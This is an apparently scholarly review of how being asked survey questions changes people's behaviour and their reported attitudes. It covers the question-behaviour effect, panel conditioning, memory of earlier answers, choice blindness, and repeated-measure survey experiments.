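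This account could also explain why questions about risky or unhealthy behaviour have mixed results. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of −0.05 for these behaviours, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13, but individual experiments found effects in both directions. Questions about fatty food led people to eat less of it in one study, while questions about illegal drugs increased drug use in another. Students asked about skipping class and drinking did more of both, perhaps because the questions reminded them how much they enjoyed these activities.

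The broader evidence gives the theory less support. Stating an attitude repeatedly makes it easier to recall, so asking more questions should have a larger effect, and so should asking about familiar behaviours. Wood and colleagues found neither pattern. They did find larger effects where more people had answered the questions and held favourable attitudes, but this accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the variation between studies and disappeared once they allowed for other differences. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the successful blood donation trial still found an effect after a year, when any boost to memory should have worn off. One experiment did find that questions made attitudes more accessible and that this affected which snack people chose, but it had only 127 participants, and Miles and colleagues scored its risk of bias at 12 out of 14.

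Spangenberg and others instead explain the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own standards. Asking people whether they will recycle may remind them that they ought to and often haven't, and they can relieve the discomfort by recycling. If so, effects should be largest where failing to act would make people feel bad. But Wood and colleagues had raters judge how uncomfortable the participants in each study would have felt, and these ratings did not predict the size of the effect. Effects were also larger for purchases (0.34) than for good deeds such as giving blood (0.19), though few people feel guilty about failing to buy something.

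An experiment by Mark Conner and colleagues, described by Wilding and colleagues, tested dissonance against attitude accessibility as explanations of the question-behaviour effect. It drew on a classic finding that payment can prevent dissonance, because people can tell themselves that they acted for the money. The researchers sent people a questionnaire about bowel screening and offered some of them £5 to complete it. Without the payment, 97.8 percent returned the screening kit. With it, 94.3 percent did, almost the same as the 94.5 percent in a control group that got an unrelated questionnaire. This fits the dissonance account, as does a similar study of cervical screening. But nearly everyone in all three groups returned the kit, which is far from typical of the people screening programmes most want to reach. In Wood and colleagues' review, by contrast, the average effect was larger in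 studies that paid participants (0.36) than in those that didn't (0.19). Payment was more common in laboratory studies, which may explain some of the difference. As of 2016, no published study of the question-behaviour effect had measured dissonance directly and tested whether it produced the change in behaviour.

Sherman suggested that people imagine themselves acting when they make a prediction, and that they recall the imagined scene when they have the opportunity to act. Later researchers proposed that fluency, the ease with which a thought comes to mind, also plays a role. In their view, a person who has already decided once finds the decision easier the second time and mistakes this ease for a wish to act. Chris Janiszewski and Pierre Chandon tested this with new brands of ice cream. Asking about a single brand changed later behaviour, but asking about two brands or about ice cream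 in general did not. On this account, effects should be larger when the question closely matches the later action and when the action is easy to imagine. But in Wood and colleagues' data, close matches made no difference, and effects were smaller for actions that raters judged easier to imagine.

Spangenberg and colleagues compared the explanations by listing what each kind of theory predicts about the features of an experiment and counting how many predictions were right. Dissonance and related theories got 7 of 12 right. Theories in which the question creates an intention that lasts until the person fulfils it got 5 of 10, fluency theories got 2 of 7, and attitude theories got 2 of 8. I would not put much weight on this ranking, and its compilers themselves describe the tally as only a rough guide. Some of the successes were predictions that a feature would make no difference, which a noisy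 analysis can easily confirm. The analysis also took one feature at a time, although experiments that share one feature often share others. Spangenberg was also among those who first proposed the dissonance explanation.

When Wood and colleagues analysed the features together, the effect was larger for socially desirable, low-risk behaviours and in student samples, and it varied with the difficulty of the behaviour. These results don't identify a single mechanism, and several may operate in different settings. If the average effect is as small as the preregistered trials suggest, many of the experiments that seemed to support a particular mechanism were probably too small to test it.

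### Asking more often

All of these mechanisms give some reason to expect that asking more questions would have a larger effect, by strengthening the attitude, adding to the discomfort or making people rehearse the imagined scene again. Rodrigues and colleagues looked for this pattern in five trials that compared more intensive measurement with less. Some compared a full assessment with a brief one, and others varied how many times researchers questioned people. More intensive measurement added only 0.02 standard deviations to the effect.

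The confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.33, which is too wide to show whether asking repeatedly has an extra effect. If asking once had an effect of 0.06 and each of four further rounds added the same again, the extra effect would be 0.24. Both that figure and zero fall inside the interval. The five trials also disagreed with one another far more than chance would explain, so the average of 0.02 may combine trials in which intensive measurement increased the behaviour with others in which it reduced it.

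The larger reviews don't show how repeated questioning over months affects behaviour. Wood and colleagues and Wilding and colleagues both found no link between the number of questions and the size of the effect, but most of the studies Wood and colleagues reviewed used a single question about intentions or predictions. More importantly, asking ten questions in one sitting is not the same as asking one question a month for ten months. Both reviews found that the effect shrinks as more time passes between the question and the behaviour, although Spangenberg and colleagues found no significant decline. If the effect does fade, a second interview might restore it, and Wood and colleagues suggest "top-up" questions to make the change last. In that case, a panel that interviews people every month might unintentionally keep renewing the effect.

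One trial in Miles and colleagues' review comes close to isolating the effect of repetition. Jennifer Barber and colleagues interviewed women aged 18 to 20 about pregnancy and contraception every week for a year, and interviewed a control group only at the beginning and end. With 186 women at follow-up, a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. Detecting an extra effect of 0.06 from repeated questioning would take about 4,400 people in each group. That total of 8,800 is roughly seven times the number of people in all five trials of intensive measurement combined.

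## How repeated interviews change reported attitudes

A respondent can go on thinking about a survey after it ends. Suppose an interviewer asks a man whether immigration to his country is too high, and he has little to say. He may then read an article about immigration that he would otherwise have skipped, or ask his sister what she thinks. If he does, he will have more considerations to draw on when the interviewer returns six months later. Nobody argued with him in the first interview, and his new answer may be sincere, but he is no longer representative of people who were not interviewed.

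Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith (2009), in *Attitudes over time*, developed this idea as the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, explain that under this hypothesis, the questions lead some people to reflect in private, discuss the issues with friends and family, or follow the news more closely between interviews. Some of them then form an opinion where they had none, and others revise the one they had.

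If this is right, people should say "don't know" less often in later interviews. Their answers should also change less between interviews and be more consistent across related questions. Attitude scales should therefore become more reliable, meaning that more of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people rather than noise. These changes should be largest between the first and second interviews, because a topic can be new to someone only once. They should also be largest among people who had given the topic little thought.

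The hypothesis doesn't predict which way opinion will move, so the average answer may not change. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability*, a study of the British Household Panel, therefore examined how consistent people's political answers were with one another, and noted a consensus that conditioning has at most a negligible effect on the overall distribution of answers. But a change in reliability alone can mislead researchers. Suppose two attitudes correlate at 0.6, but half of the variation in each measured score is noise. The measured correlation will be about 0.30. If repeated interviews reduce the noise to 40 percent, it will rise to 0.36, and a researcher may conclude that people's politics have become more ideological, although the correlation between the underlying attitudes is still 0.6.

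### Thinking and repeating in the laboratory

The psychologist William McGuire argued in 1960 that people's beliefs often conflict because people rarely consider them side by side. If a questionnaire asks about related beliefs together, people may notice the conflict and resolve it. McGuire called this the Socratic effect because questions alone cause it.

Wyer and Albarracín (2005), in *Belief Formation Organization and Change*, explain how researchers measure it. Take two statements, A and C, where A is a possible cause of C. A person's belief in C should equal

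P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A).

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the government will cut fuel tax. She puts the chance of heavier traffic at 80 percent if it does and 30 percent if it doesn't. These answers imply a 60 percent chance of heavier traffic (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), but she says 40 percent when asked directly. An ideal Bayesian reasoner's answers would not have this 20-point gap. The Socratic effect predicts that her gap will be smaller when she is asked again, even if she learns nothing new about taxes or traffic.

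In 1972 Rosen and Wyer asked people about sets of related beliefs, each containing premises and a conclusion, in two sessions a week apart. The beliefs were more consistent in the second session. Henninger and Wyer later found that this happened only when the first questionnaire asked about the conclusion before the premises. People who saw the premises first gave consistent answers from the start and did not improve. It seems that people find it easier to adjust a conclusion to fit their premises than the other way round. Someone who has already written down the conclusion can't adjust it during that session, so part of the apparent change over a week may have happened within minutes and gone unreported until the second session. The effect may also depend on culture, since Wyer and Albarracín cite a study that found it among Western participants but not among Asian ones.

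People can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The woman could close her gap either by raising her direct answer to 60 percent or by lowering her probability for the tax cut to 20 percent, and she may leave the wrong answer unchanged. Thinking can also push an attitude further in the direction it already leaned. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (1975), Tesser and Cowan had 64 students read short descriptions of fictitious people, of four or eight adjectives each, and rate how much they liked them from −7 to +7. They then picked four people whom each student had moderately liked or disliked. The student reread each description, spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and gave a new rating. After thinking, 52 percent of the ratings had become more extreme, compared with 39 percent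 after the distraction.

The difference only just reached statistical significance, and it came almost entirely from the shorter descriptions. With four adjectives, ratings became 0.53 points more extreme on average after thought and 0.34 points less extreme after distraction. With eight, they became about 0.13 points less extreme after either. Tesser and Cowan had predicted this, reasoning that a shorter description leaves people more room to imagine details that match their first impression. But students who had spent the time thinking did not list more such details when asked to write down their thoughts. The list may have been a poor measure, since students reported that writing it changed their feelings about the person, which is a case of measurement reactivity.

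*A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) reports that experiments have repeatedly found that more opportunity to think makes attitudes more extreme. But *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (Min, 2005) found that merely thinking about an issue made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for those attitudes made them slightly less extreme. A survey that asks people to explain their opinions could therefore have the opposite effect from one that only asks what their opinions are.

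Panels also make people repeat their opinions, which may itself have an effect. In 1984 Martha Powell and Russell Fazio found that people who had expressed an attitude more often could report it faster, but the attitude was no more extreme. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suspected that the rating scales had hidden a change, because people could remember roughly which number they had circled. They questioned 150 students on political issues such as abortion rights and nuclear power, asking each student about a given issue zero, one, three or five times. Half the students answered on a nine-point scale, and the other half only chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale.

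Students who had chosen between two words gave more extreme final ratings on issues that had come up more often, while repetition made no difference for those who had used the nine-point scale. However, the contrast between the groups was not quite significant, and the two-word format may have forced neutral students to pick a side and then stick with it. Downing and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 61 students said aloud how they felt about each issue and could say that they had no strong feelings.

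| Times the student had already spoken about the issue | Average distance of the rating from neutral (maximum 14) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

The upward trend was significant, but most of it came from issues that students had discussed five times in one sitting. A panel that repeats a question once a year is closer to the second row, where there was no increase. The students also tended to explain themselves less with each repetition, so they probably weren't thinking harder about the issue each time. Downing and colleagues suggest that simply practising a response strengthens it.

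These experiments make the cognitive stimulus hypothesis plausible, but the longest lasted a week. In a panel, months may pass between interviews, and people hear about political issues from many other sources in the meantime.

### Separating conditioning from drop-out

*Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) describes the basic problem of tracking opinion with a panel. If answers shift between waves, opinion may really have changed, the interviews may have made people reflect, or the people who left the panel may have differed from those who stayed.

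Suppose half the members of a new panel follow politics closely. A year later, 90 percent of these members return for a second interview, but only 70 percent of the others do. Among those who return, about 56 percent follow politics closely, even though nobody's habits have changed.

Researchers can interview a fresh sample at the same time as the panel's second wave. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* (Toepoel, Das and van Soest, 2009) similarly compares an experienced panel with a completely new one. The panel and the fresh sample have lived through the same year, so news events can't explain a difference between them, but drop-out from the panel still can. In the example, the fresh sample would show 50 percent and the panel 56 percent, and an analyst who overlooked drop-out would conclude that interviews make people follow politics.

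The comparison is fairer if the fresh sample is also the start of a new panel. The researcher can then use the first answers of only those newcomers who return for a second interview. If newcomers drop out in the same way as the original members did, the figure for this group will also be 56 percent, and the apparent effect of the interviews will disappear.

Halpern-Manners used overlapping panels from the General Social Survey, a major American survey that in 2006 began interviewing people up to three times at two-year intervals. He compared people who had joined in 2006 with people who had joined in 2008, within the same wave, and concluded that conditioning could affect a wide range of attitudes and behaviours. The method assumes that the two groups would have been alike apart from their experience of the survey, which may not hold if, for instance, recruitment went better in one year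 than in the other.

Random assignment within a panel avoids that assumption. *Respondent Conditioning in Online Panel Surveys* reports two experiments in which researchers switched the order in which panel members received questionnaires. Other researchers have varied how often members receive surveys. Even with random assignment, people who receive more surveys may be more likely to leave, so the groups can become less alike as the experiment goes on.

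### Evidence from panels

The prediction about "don't know" answers has some support. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, compared experienced respondents with novices on questions most people would find hard. Novices said "don't know" significantly more often, but the opinions the two groups expressed did not differ systematically.

Repeated interviews can help many people form an opinion without visibly changing a survey's overall result. Suppose 15 percent of people have no opinion on a question and the rest divide evenly. After several interviews, a third of the undecided form an opinion, and they split 70 to 30 in favour. Support among people with an opinion rises only from 50 to about 51 percent.

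The evidence that attitudes become firmer is weaker. Sturgis and colleagues found support for the hypothesis, but Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* that the study was observational. Pennay and colleagues later tested the hypothesis with Life in Australia, an online panel whose members had answered the same questions about social cohesion in four waves. The questions were grouped under five broad attitudes, and the researchers checked how closely the answers in each group reflected a single underlying attitude. The match improved for two attitudes, stayed about the same for two and got worse for one. Across 33 individual questions, answers were almost as likely to become less consistent over time as more consistent.

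Higher consistency would not have been enough to confirm the cognitive stimulus hypothesis, because some attitudes rarely change and some respondents repeat an answer to save effort. Pennay and colleagues also found that answers became slightly more socially desirable, although they had expected people to become more candid as they got used to the panel. Overall, they found little evidence for the hypothesis.

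Two large experiments varied how often people took surveys. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes one on the American Trends Panel, whose members take about two surveys a month. In November 2019, the whole panel answered questions about news and the media. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,000 members to get no more questions on the subject until August 2020 and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August, both groups and a cohort of new recruits answered some of the original questions.

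This design can detect two kinds of conditioning. If a single survey is enough to change people, the 1,000 should differ from the new recruits. If the effect builds up over repeated surveys, the 10,855 should differ from the 1,000. Pew found no sign that either kind had made people follow the news more, discuss politics more or identify more with a party. A separate comparison of cohorts suggested that joining the panel made people slightly more likely to register to vote.

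In three of six analyses of news habits and political discussion, panel members reported less of these activities than they would have without the earlier interviews. Pew considers this a likely improvement because it thinks newcomers exaggerate their interest in public affairs and become more honest as they come to trust the researchers. That is plausible, since a "yes" in Pew's surveys rarely leads to extra questions, which gives people little reason to learn to answer "no". But Pew decided in advance to treat increases as harmful and decreases as probably helpful, so the results can't test that interpretation. Showing that the later reports were more accurate would require an independent record of what people read or watched.

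Cornesse and colleagues studied an even sharper increase in survey frequency. When the COVID-19 pandemic reached Germany in 2020, researchers invited 5,598 members of the German Internet Panel to answer a survey every week for 16 weeks, in addition to their usual survey every two months. A randomly chosen control group of 799 kept to the usual schedule. The extra surveys had minor effects on answers to the regular survey, and only on questions directly related to the pandemic study. In three of the ten regular waves from the start of the experiment, people in the weekly group were less likely to respond than the control group, so drop-out may have had some influence on these results too.

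Both experiments provide evidence against large effects, but neither rules out small ones. Because the groups that received fewer surveys were small, a simple comparison on an evenly divided yes-or-no question could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more, even if everyone responded. Dividing the German panel in half would have lowered this threshold to about 3.5 points. The German experiment also couldn't show the effect of a first interview, because even its newest members had already received invitations to ten regular waves. If most of the change comes early, as the hypothesis predicts, it would already have happened in both groups.

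Timing may also explain some of the differences between studies. In an experiment on an internet panel, Halpern-Manners randomly varied which questions people received in a first survey and re-interviewed them a month or a year later. The first survey tended to affect later answers more after a month than after a year, and more for questions about past events that are hard to recall on the spot. The experiment dealt with misconduct such as drunk driving, so the results may not apply to attitudes. Cornesse and colleagues describe another experiment in which earlier questions about drug and alcohol use still affected answers a year later. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, conclude that research has not yet clearly shown when conditioning occurs.

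Repeated interviews may change knowledge more easily than opinion. Cornesse and colleagues cite research that found conditioning in knowledge questions but not in questions about attitudes or behaviour. This makes sense, because people can learn a fact from a question that gives them no reason to take a side. Pew gives the example of asking people whether they approve of how Nancy Pelosi is handling her job as Speaker of the House. Anyone who reads the question learns who the Speaker is, which 41 percent of American adults could not say in one poll.

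### Inflation forecasts and first reports

Repeated interviews can change the inflation forecasts people report. Economists Gwangmin Kim and Carola Binder studied the Survey of Consumer Expectations, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions people every month for up to a year. The longer people have been in the panel, the lower the inflation they forecast and the less uncertain they are about it. Kim and Binder call this "learning through survey". Such learning is likely with inflation because few households have a forecast ready when they join, they know the question will come back next month, and they can easily look up the current rate in the meantime.

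In 2018, the psychologist Patrick Shrout and colleagues found that when people report their feelings or symptoms repeatedly, the first report tends to be higher than later ones. To check whether people were just feeling better over time, the researchers randomly varied when participants started and compared newcomers with experienced participants on the same date. They concluded that first reports run too high, and called this initial elevation bias. It was stronger for inner states than for behaviour, and for negative moods than for positive ones. Later studies have not settled how general the effect is.

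Reflection between interviews is a less natural explanation here than for inflation. Someone rating her anxiety for the first time has no earlier rating to compare it with. She may also assume that researchers who ask about anxiety expect her to have some. By the second interview, she has a reference point and knows that the question is routine.

The error that repeated interviews introduce depends on the study's design. Suppose average anxiety is 4.0 in people's first reports and 3.5 in all later ones, though nobody's actual anxiety changes. If everyone joins a study at the same time, the average falls by half a point between the first two rounds, and a useless therapy given in between will seem to have worked unless there is a control group. In a panel that replaces one-twelfth of its members every month, the monthly average stays at about 3.54, so the trend for the whole population is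 correct, but individual members' reported anxiety still typically falls after their first month. Similarly, a steady mix of new and experienced members keeps the trend in inflation forecasts accurate, but the average is still too low as a measure of what people outside the panel expect.

### Distorting opinion or helping to form it

Researchers disagree about whether such changes harm the data. *Respondent Conditioning in Online Panel Surveys* argues that conditioning is not purely negative, because people also learn how interviews work. If a respondent misunderstands a question the first time and understands it the second, the second answer is better, whatever the survey's purpose.

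Reactivity is harder to judge when the person has changed, and not just the report. The man who read up on immigration after his first interview now has a more considered opinion. A researcher who wants to know what people would think if they gave the matter some attention should prefer his second answer, but a polling company that wants to know what the public thinks now should prefer his first, because most of the public has not been interviewed. Similarly, a household that has never looked up the inflation rate may forecast it poorly, but a central bank still needs to know that forecast because the household uses it to decide what to buy and what pay rise to ask for.

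A drop in "don't know" answers is also not enough to show that surveys improve opinions. Respondents may have formed a real opinion, or they may have learned that interviewers prefer some answer to none. A real opinion should stay fairly stable, fit with the person's other views and help to predict their behavior. The Australian results show little sign of stability or consistency with other views. The laboratory work adds to the doubt, because both thought and repetition can make an attitude more extreme without adding information.

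Official records can show whether people's behaviour has changed or only their answers. Cornesse and colleagues describe a study by Ruben Bach and Stephanie Eckman, who linked a German employment panel to administrative data. Over successive interviews, unemployed members increasingly said they had taken part in government employment programmes, and the records confirmed it. Their participation rose more than that of comparable people outside the panel, and each further interview added to the effect. Some of them may have learned from the interviews about help they didn't know was available. A ministry using the panel to estimate how many unemployed people join these programmes would have got too high a figure, even though the respondents answered truthfully.

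## Consistency with an earlier answer

People who have already answered a question have a reason to repeat their answer, even if they have since changed their minds. Suppose a survey experiment asks a man whether the government should spend more or less on foreign aid, and he says "less". Ten minutes later he reads that foreign aid takes up about 1 percent of the federal budget, far less than he had thought, and the survey asks him again. If he had read this first, he might have said "about the same". But changing his answer now would mean admitting, at least to himself, that he hadn't known much about the subject. If he repeats "less" for that reason, the experiment will understate the effect of the information.

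### Why people might stick to an answer

Cognitive dissonance, one of the proposed causes of the question-behaviour effect, could also make people stick to an answer. In Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, any conflict among people's beliefs and actions can cause discomfort, which they reduce by changing whatever is easiest to change. The idea that payment prevents dissonance comes from an experiment in which Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated their enjoyment from −5 to +5. Those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged 1.35. Festinger argued that students who had lied for only a dollar felt better if they decided that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Answering a survey is a much smaller act than lying to a stranger, but the man in the example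 could avoid some discomfort by deciding that even 1 percent is too much.

Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that people could become consistent with their earlier answers without feeling discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people who are unsure what they think infer their attitudes as an observer would, from what they have said and done. A respondent who remembers saying "less" concludes that he must be against foreign aid. Dissonance requires a conflict with something the person already believes, whereas self-perception should mostly affect people whose views are vague. If Zaller and Feldman are right that few people have a ready-made position on most policies, self-perception should be able to affect many survey respondents.

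Robert Cialdini puts more weight on social pressure. Because other people value consistency, someone who has committed to a position feels that she should stand by it, especially if she committed publicly, freely and with some effort. An answer given aloud to an interviewer has more of these features than an anonymous click on a web page. In 1995 Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a preference-for-consistency scale, which includes questions about, for example, how much it matters to people that others can predict their behaviour. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) reports that about half of the people in that work showed a strong preference for consistency, and that people who score higher on the scale give more repeatable answers to questionnaires. This fits Cialdini's theory, but people with firm opinions might also score higher,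 and they might repeat their answers because they still believe them.

A large replication has weakened the case for dissonance. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported an experiment in 39 laboratories, in which 4,898 people wrote either an essay against their own view or an essay on a neutral subject. Some of those who argued against their own view had been told they were free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that these people will change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Their attitudes did not differ significantly from those of people who had been given no choice. But people who had argued against their own view did move toward the position they had argued for, compared with those who had written the neutral essay. Stating a position therefore seems to affect attitudes even if discomfort is not the reason. The reason may instead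 be that writing an essay makes people think of arguments, which ticking a box may not do.

### The foot in the door

The first experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, happened to use a survey. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported phoning housewives in Palo Alto, California, to ask a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked the same women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who received only the second call. With 36 women in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 52 percentage points. Women in another group agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller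 never asked them. A third of these women agreed to the visit, so answering the questions may have had more effect than agreeing to answer them, although the groups are too small to be sure.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly road safety sign on their front lawns. When this was the first request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of people who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Among people who had first signed a petition to keep California beautiful, about 47 percent agreed. Consistency with a particular commitment doesn't easily explain that result, because the petition had nothing to do with driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people had come to see themselves as the kind of person who supports good causes, which is close to Bem's theory.

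Later studies found much smaller effects. Meta-analyses from the 1980s put the average correlation at about 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 is roughly the difference between 45 and 55 percent of people agreeing. In the first of these reviews, by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. A study by Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues suggests one reason for the variation. People with a low preference for consistency became less likely to help when researchers reminded them that they had helped before.

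These experiments are only indirect evidence about repeated survey questions. The second request differs from the first, and people can want to be helpful both times without caring whether they are consistent.

### Remembering the first answer

To stay consistent with an earlier answer, a person needs some idea of what it was. Researchers can ask people to reproduce an answer, but those who succeed don't necessarily remember it. They may still hold the same opinion and work out the answer again, or they may guess correctly.

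In 1990 the survey researchers van Meurs and Saris proposed a way to separate memory from these other explanations. The researcher first asks people whether they remember their earlier answer, then asks everyone to reproduce it or make their best guess. Suppose 75 percent of those who say they remember get it right, along with 50 percent of those who say they don't. The second group succeeds through stable opinions and luck, so memory accounts for the 25-point difference. The estimate is rough because people with strong opinions may be more likely both to say they remember and to hold the same opinion twice.

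Van Meurs and Saris applied this method to a Dutch panel, using six questions with ten-point scales. After about nine minutes, between 57 and 72 percent of people could reproduce their answer, depending on the question. Van Meurs and Saris estimated that memory would stop having an effect after 24 minutes if the questions in between covered similar subjects, and after 80 minutes if they covered different ones. These estimates exclude people whose first answer was extreme, who were more likely to remember it.

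Schwarz and colleagues repeated part of this study in a laboratory in Barcelona. They asked one of the opening questions again at the end of a web survey, about 20 minutes and 127 questions later. Sixty percent of respondents correctly reproduced their answer, and the researchers estimated that 17 percent of these did so because they remembered it. Recall did not get worse with longer intervals. They also tried to make some respondents forget by having them judge for a minute whether sentences were grammatical, but this made no difference.

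Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, found that people recalled their answers best when the question was about their behaviour and worst when it was about their beliefs. The overall recall rate was 61 percent after about 20 minutes, according to Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*. They tested members of the German Internet Panel four months after they had answered questions about the environment. Some still remembered their answers, but far fewer than in studies with a single survey. Those who had forgotten were most often wrong by only one point on an 11-point scale, presumably because their views had hardly changed. Rettig and Struminskaya conclude that memory is unlikely to cause much error after four months or more.

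Memory is therefore a bigger concern when experimenters ask twice in one sitting than when panels leave long gaps between interviews. It is less clear how much memory matters for panels that question people every week or two. In the Dutch study, about 40 percent of people could still repeat their answer after two weeks, though some would have done so without remembering it.

### Defending an answer one never gave

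People can also be consistent with an answer they wrongly believe they gave. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

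Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard that secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites after they had answered. A person who had agreed that a practice was wrong would turn back the page and find that she had apparently agreed it was acceptable. When the experimenter asked participants to read out and explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had originally said.

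Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether such false answers affect later attitudes. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly moved some of their answers to the other side of the scale. One group only confirmed the altered answers, and the other also explained them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups had shifted toward the false answers, and the group that had explained them had shifted considerably more. A second experiment, with 232 people, produced the same results.

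These shifts can't come from the original opinion, which pointed the other way. They fit self-perception theory well, since the participants seem to have inferred their attitudes from a record of what they had supposedly said. Those who gave explanations may have shifted more because arguing for a position also gave them new reasons to hold it. Some participants may also have noticed something odd and gone along with it out of politeness, though that is a less convincing explanation for a shift that lasts a week. In an ordinary survey, asking people to justify an answer may therefore make them more attached to it.

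### Asking before the treatment

None of this shows how much an earlier answer affects a typical survey experiment. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this by randomly varying the design of six experiments. Some respondents answered the outcome question only after the treatment, while others also answered it beforehand or went through both conditions. Treatment effects did not differ significantly between designs, and repeated measurement made the estimates much more precise. In one experiment, on genetically modified food, many people whose answers had changed said their opinions had not. Clifford and colleagues took this as a sign that people may struggle to be consistent even when they want to be.

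The finding quickly changed how political scientists design studies. According to Liu and Zhang, 83 peer-reviewed studies cited it within four years to justify measuring the outcome more than once. But the six experiments behind it used students and online volunteers, and only one experiment put the same people through both conditions.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test with 13,163 American adults. Each respondent took part in six experiments. Two, chosen at random, used a post-only design, and the other four used repeated measurements. Three experiments gave people information or arguments, such as the share of the budget that goes to foreign aid. The other three compared two versions of a question, such as support for a drug treatment clinic a quarter of a mile or two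 miles from the respondent's home. The three samples came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits its members at random, and from Prolific and Lucid, which let people sign up.

Among people on Prolific, learning the true share of foreign aid raised support by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they answered the question only afterwards, and by 0.068 when they had also answered it beforehand. The table shows the corresponding percentage change for all 18 comparisons.

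| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid information | −26 | −39 | −12 |
| Party positions on drug imports | −56 | −25 | −30 |
| Arguments about modified food | −20 | −10 | −14 |
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | −21 | −33 | −20 |
| Affirmative action for women or minorities | −17 | −43 | −15 |
| Distance to an opioid clinic | −11 | +77 | +8 |

Sixteen of the 18 effects were smaller with repeated measurements, although only five of these differences were individually statistically significant. Pooled, they imply that asking more than once shrinks the effect by 20 percent (confidence interval 8.5 to 28.5 percent). The researchers had predicted no bias in their preregistered plan, so they probably did not go looking for this result. The version published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2026, *New Evidence and Design Considerations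 for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, also reports a consistent reduction.

The new result is more convincing than the earlier null finding because the new study was nearly ten times larger. There was also a hint of the same result in the original study, where the foreign aid information had a somewhat smaller effect among people who had answered beforehand.

The clearest exception is the opioid clinic comparison in the Prolific sample, where the effect of distance rose from 0.071 to 0.126 when people answered about both locations. That difference is significant on its own, but among 18 comparisons, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The other two samples show no similar increase. Without this comparison, the average reduction in the experiments that compared question wordings is 23 percent, close to the 21 percent in the other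 experiments. Including it lowers the average to 15 percent, which is no longer significant.

McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, provide a more serious counterexample. They set out two competing predictions for surveys that measure people's support for a policy repeatedly as they read arguments about it. People might anchor on their first answer, which would make the arguments seem weaker, or they might treat each new question as a chance to revise it, which would make the arguments seem stronger. Two experiments supported the second prediction. A respondent who sees the same question right after a new argument may reasonably think the researcher wants to know whether the argument changed her view. Repeated measurement can therefore exaggerate an effect in some settings, even if it usually seems to shrink it.

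### Is it consistency?

We would see a 20 percent reduction if one in five people repeated their first answer regardless of the treatment and everyone else answered as if for the first time. The memory studies make this plausible, but Jordan and colleagues point out that their experiments can't separate consistency from other causes. The first question might already have prompted some of the same thoughts as the treatment, or people might have guessed what the study was about and adjusted their answers.

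If people were repeating remembered answers, putting more questions between the two measurements should help them forget and bring the effect closer to its post-only size. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the number of items in between from zero to about 20 and found a slight trend in the opposite direction, with each extra item reducing the measured effect by a further 1.2 to 1.4 percent of the average effect. They describe this as small, but over ten items it would add up to 12 to 14 percent, which is not trivial beside an average reduction of 20 percent. The trend may have another cause, because people with a long gap had usually seen other repeated questions in between.

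This result is only weak evidence against the memory explanation. Most people finished the survey in five to ten minutes, and Schwarz and colleagues found no decline in recall even over longer intervals. If people remember their answers equally well after one minute and after eight, the distance between the questions shouldn't matter. The finding still suggests that experimenters gain little by moving the two questions to opposite ends of a short survey.

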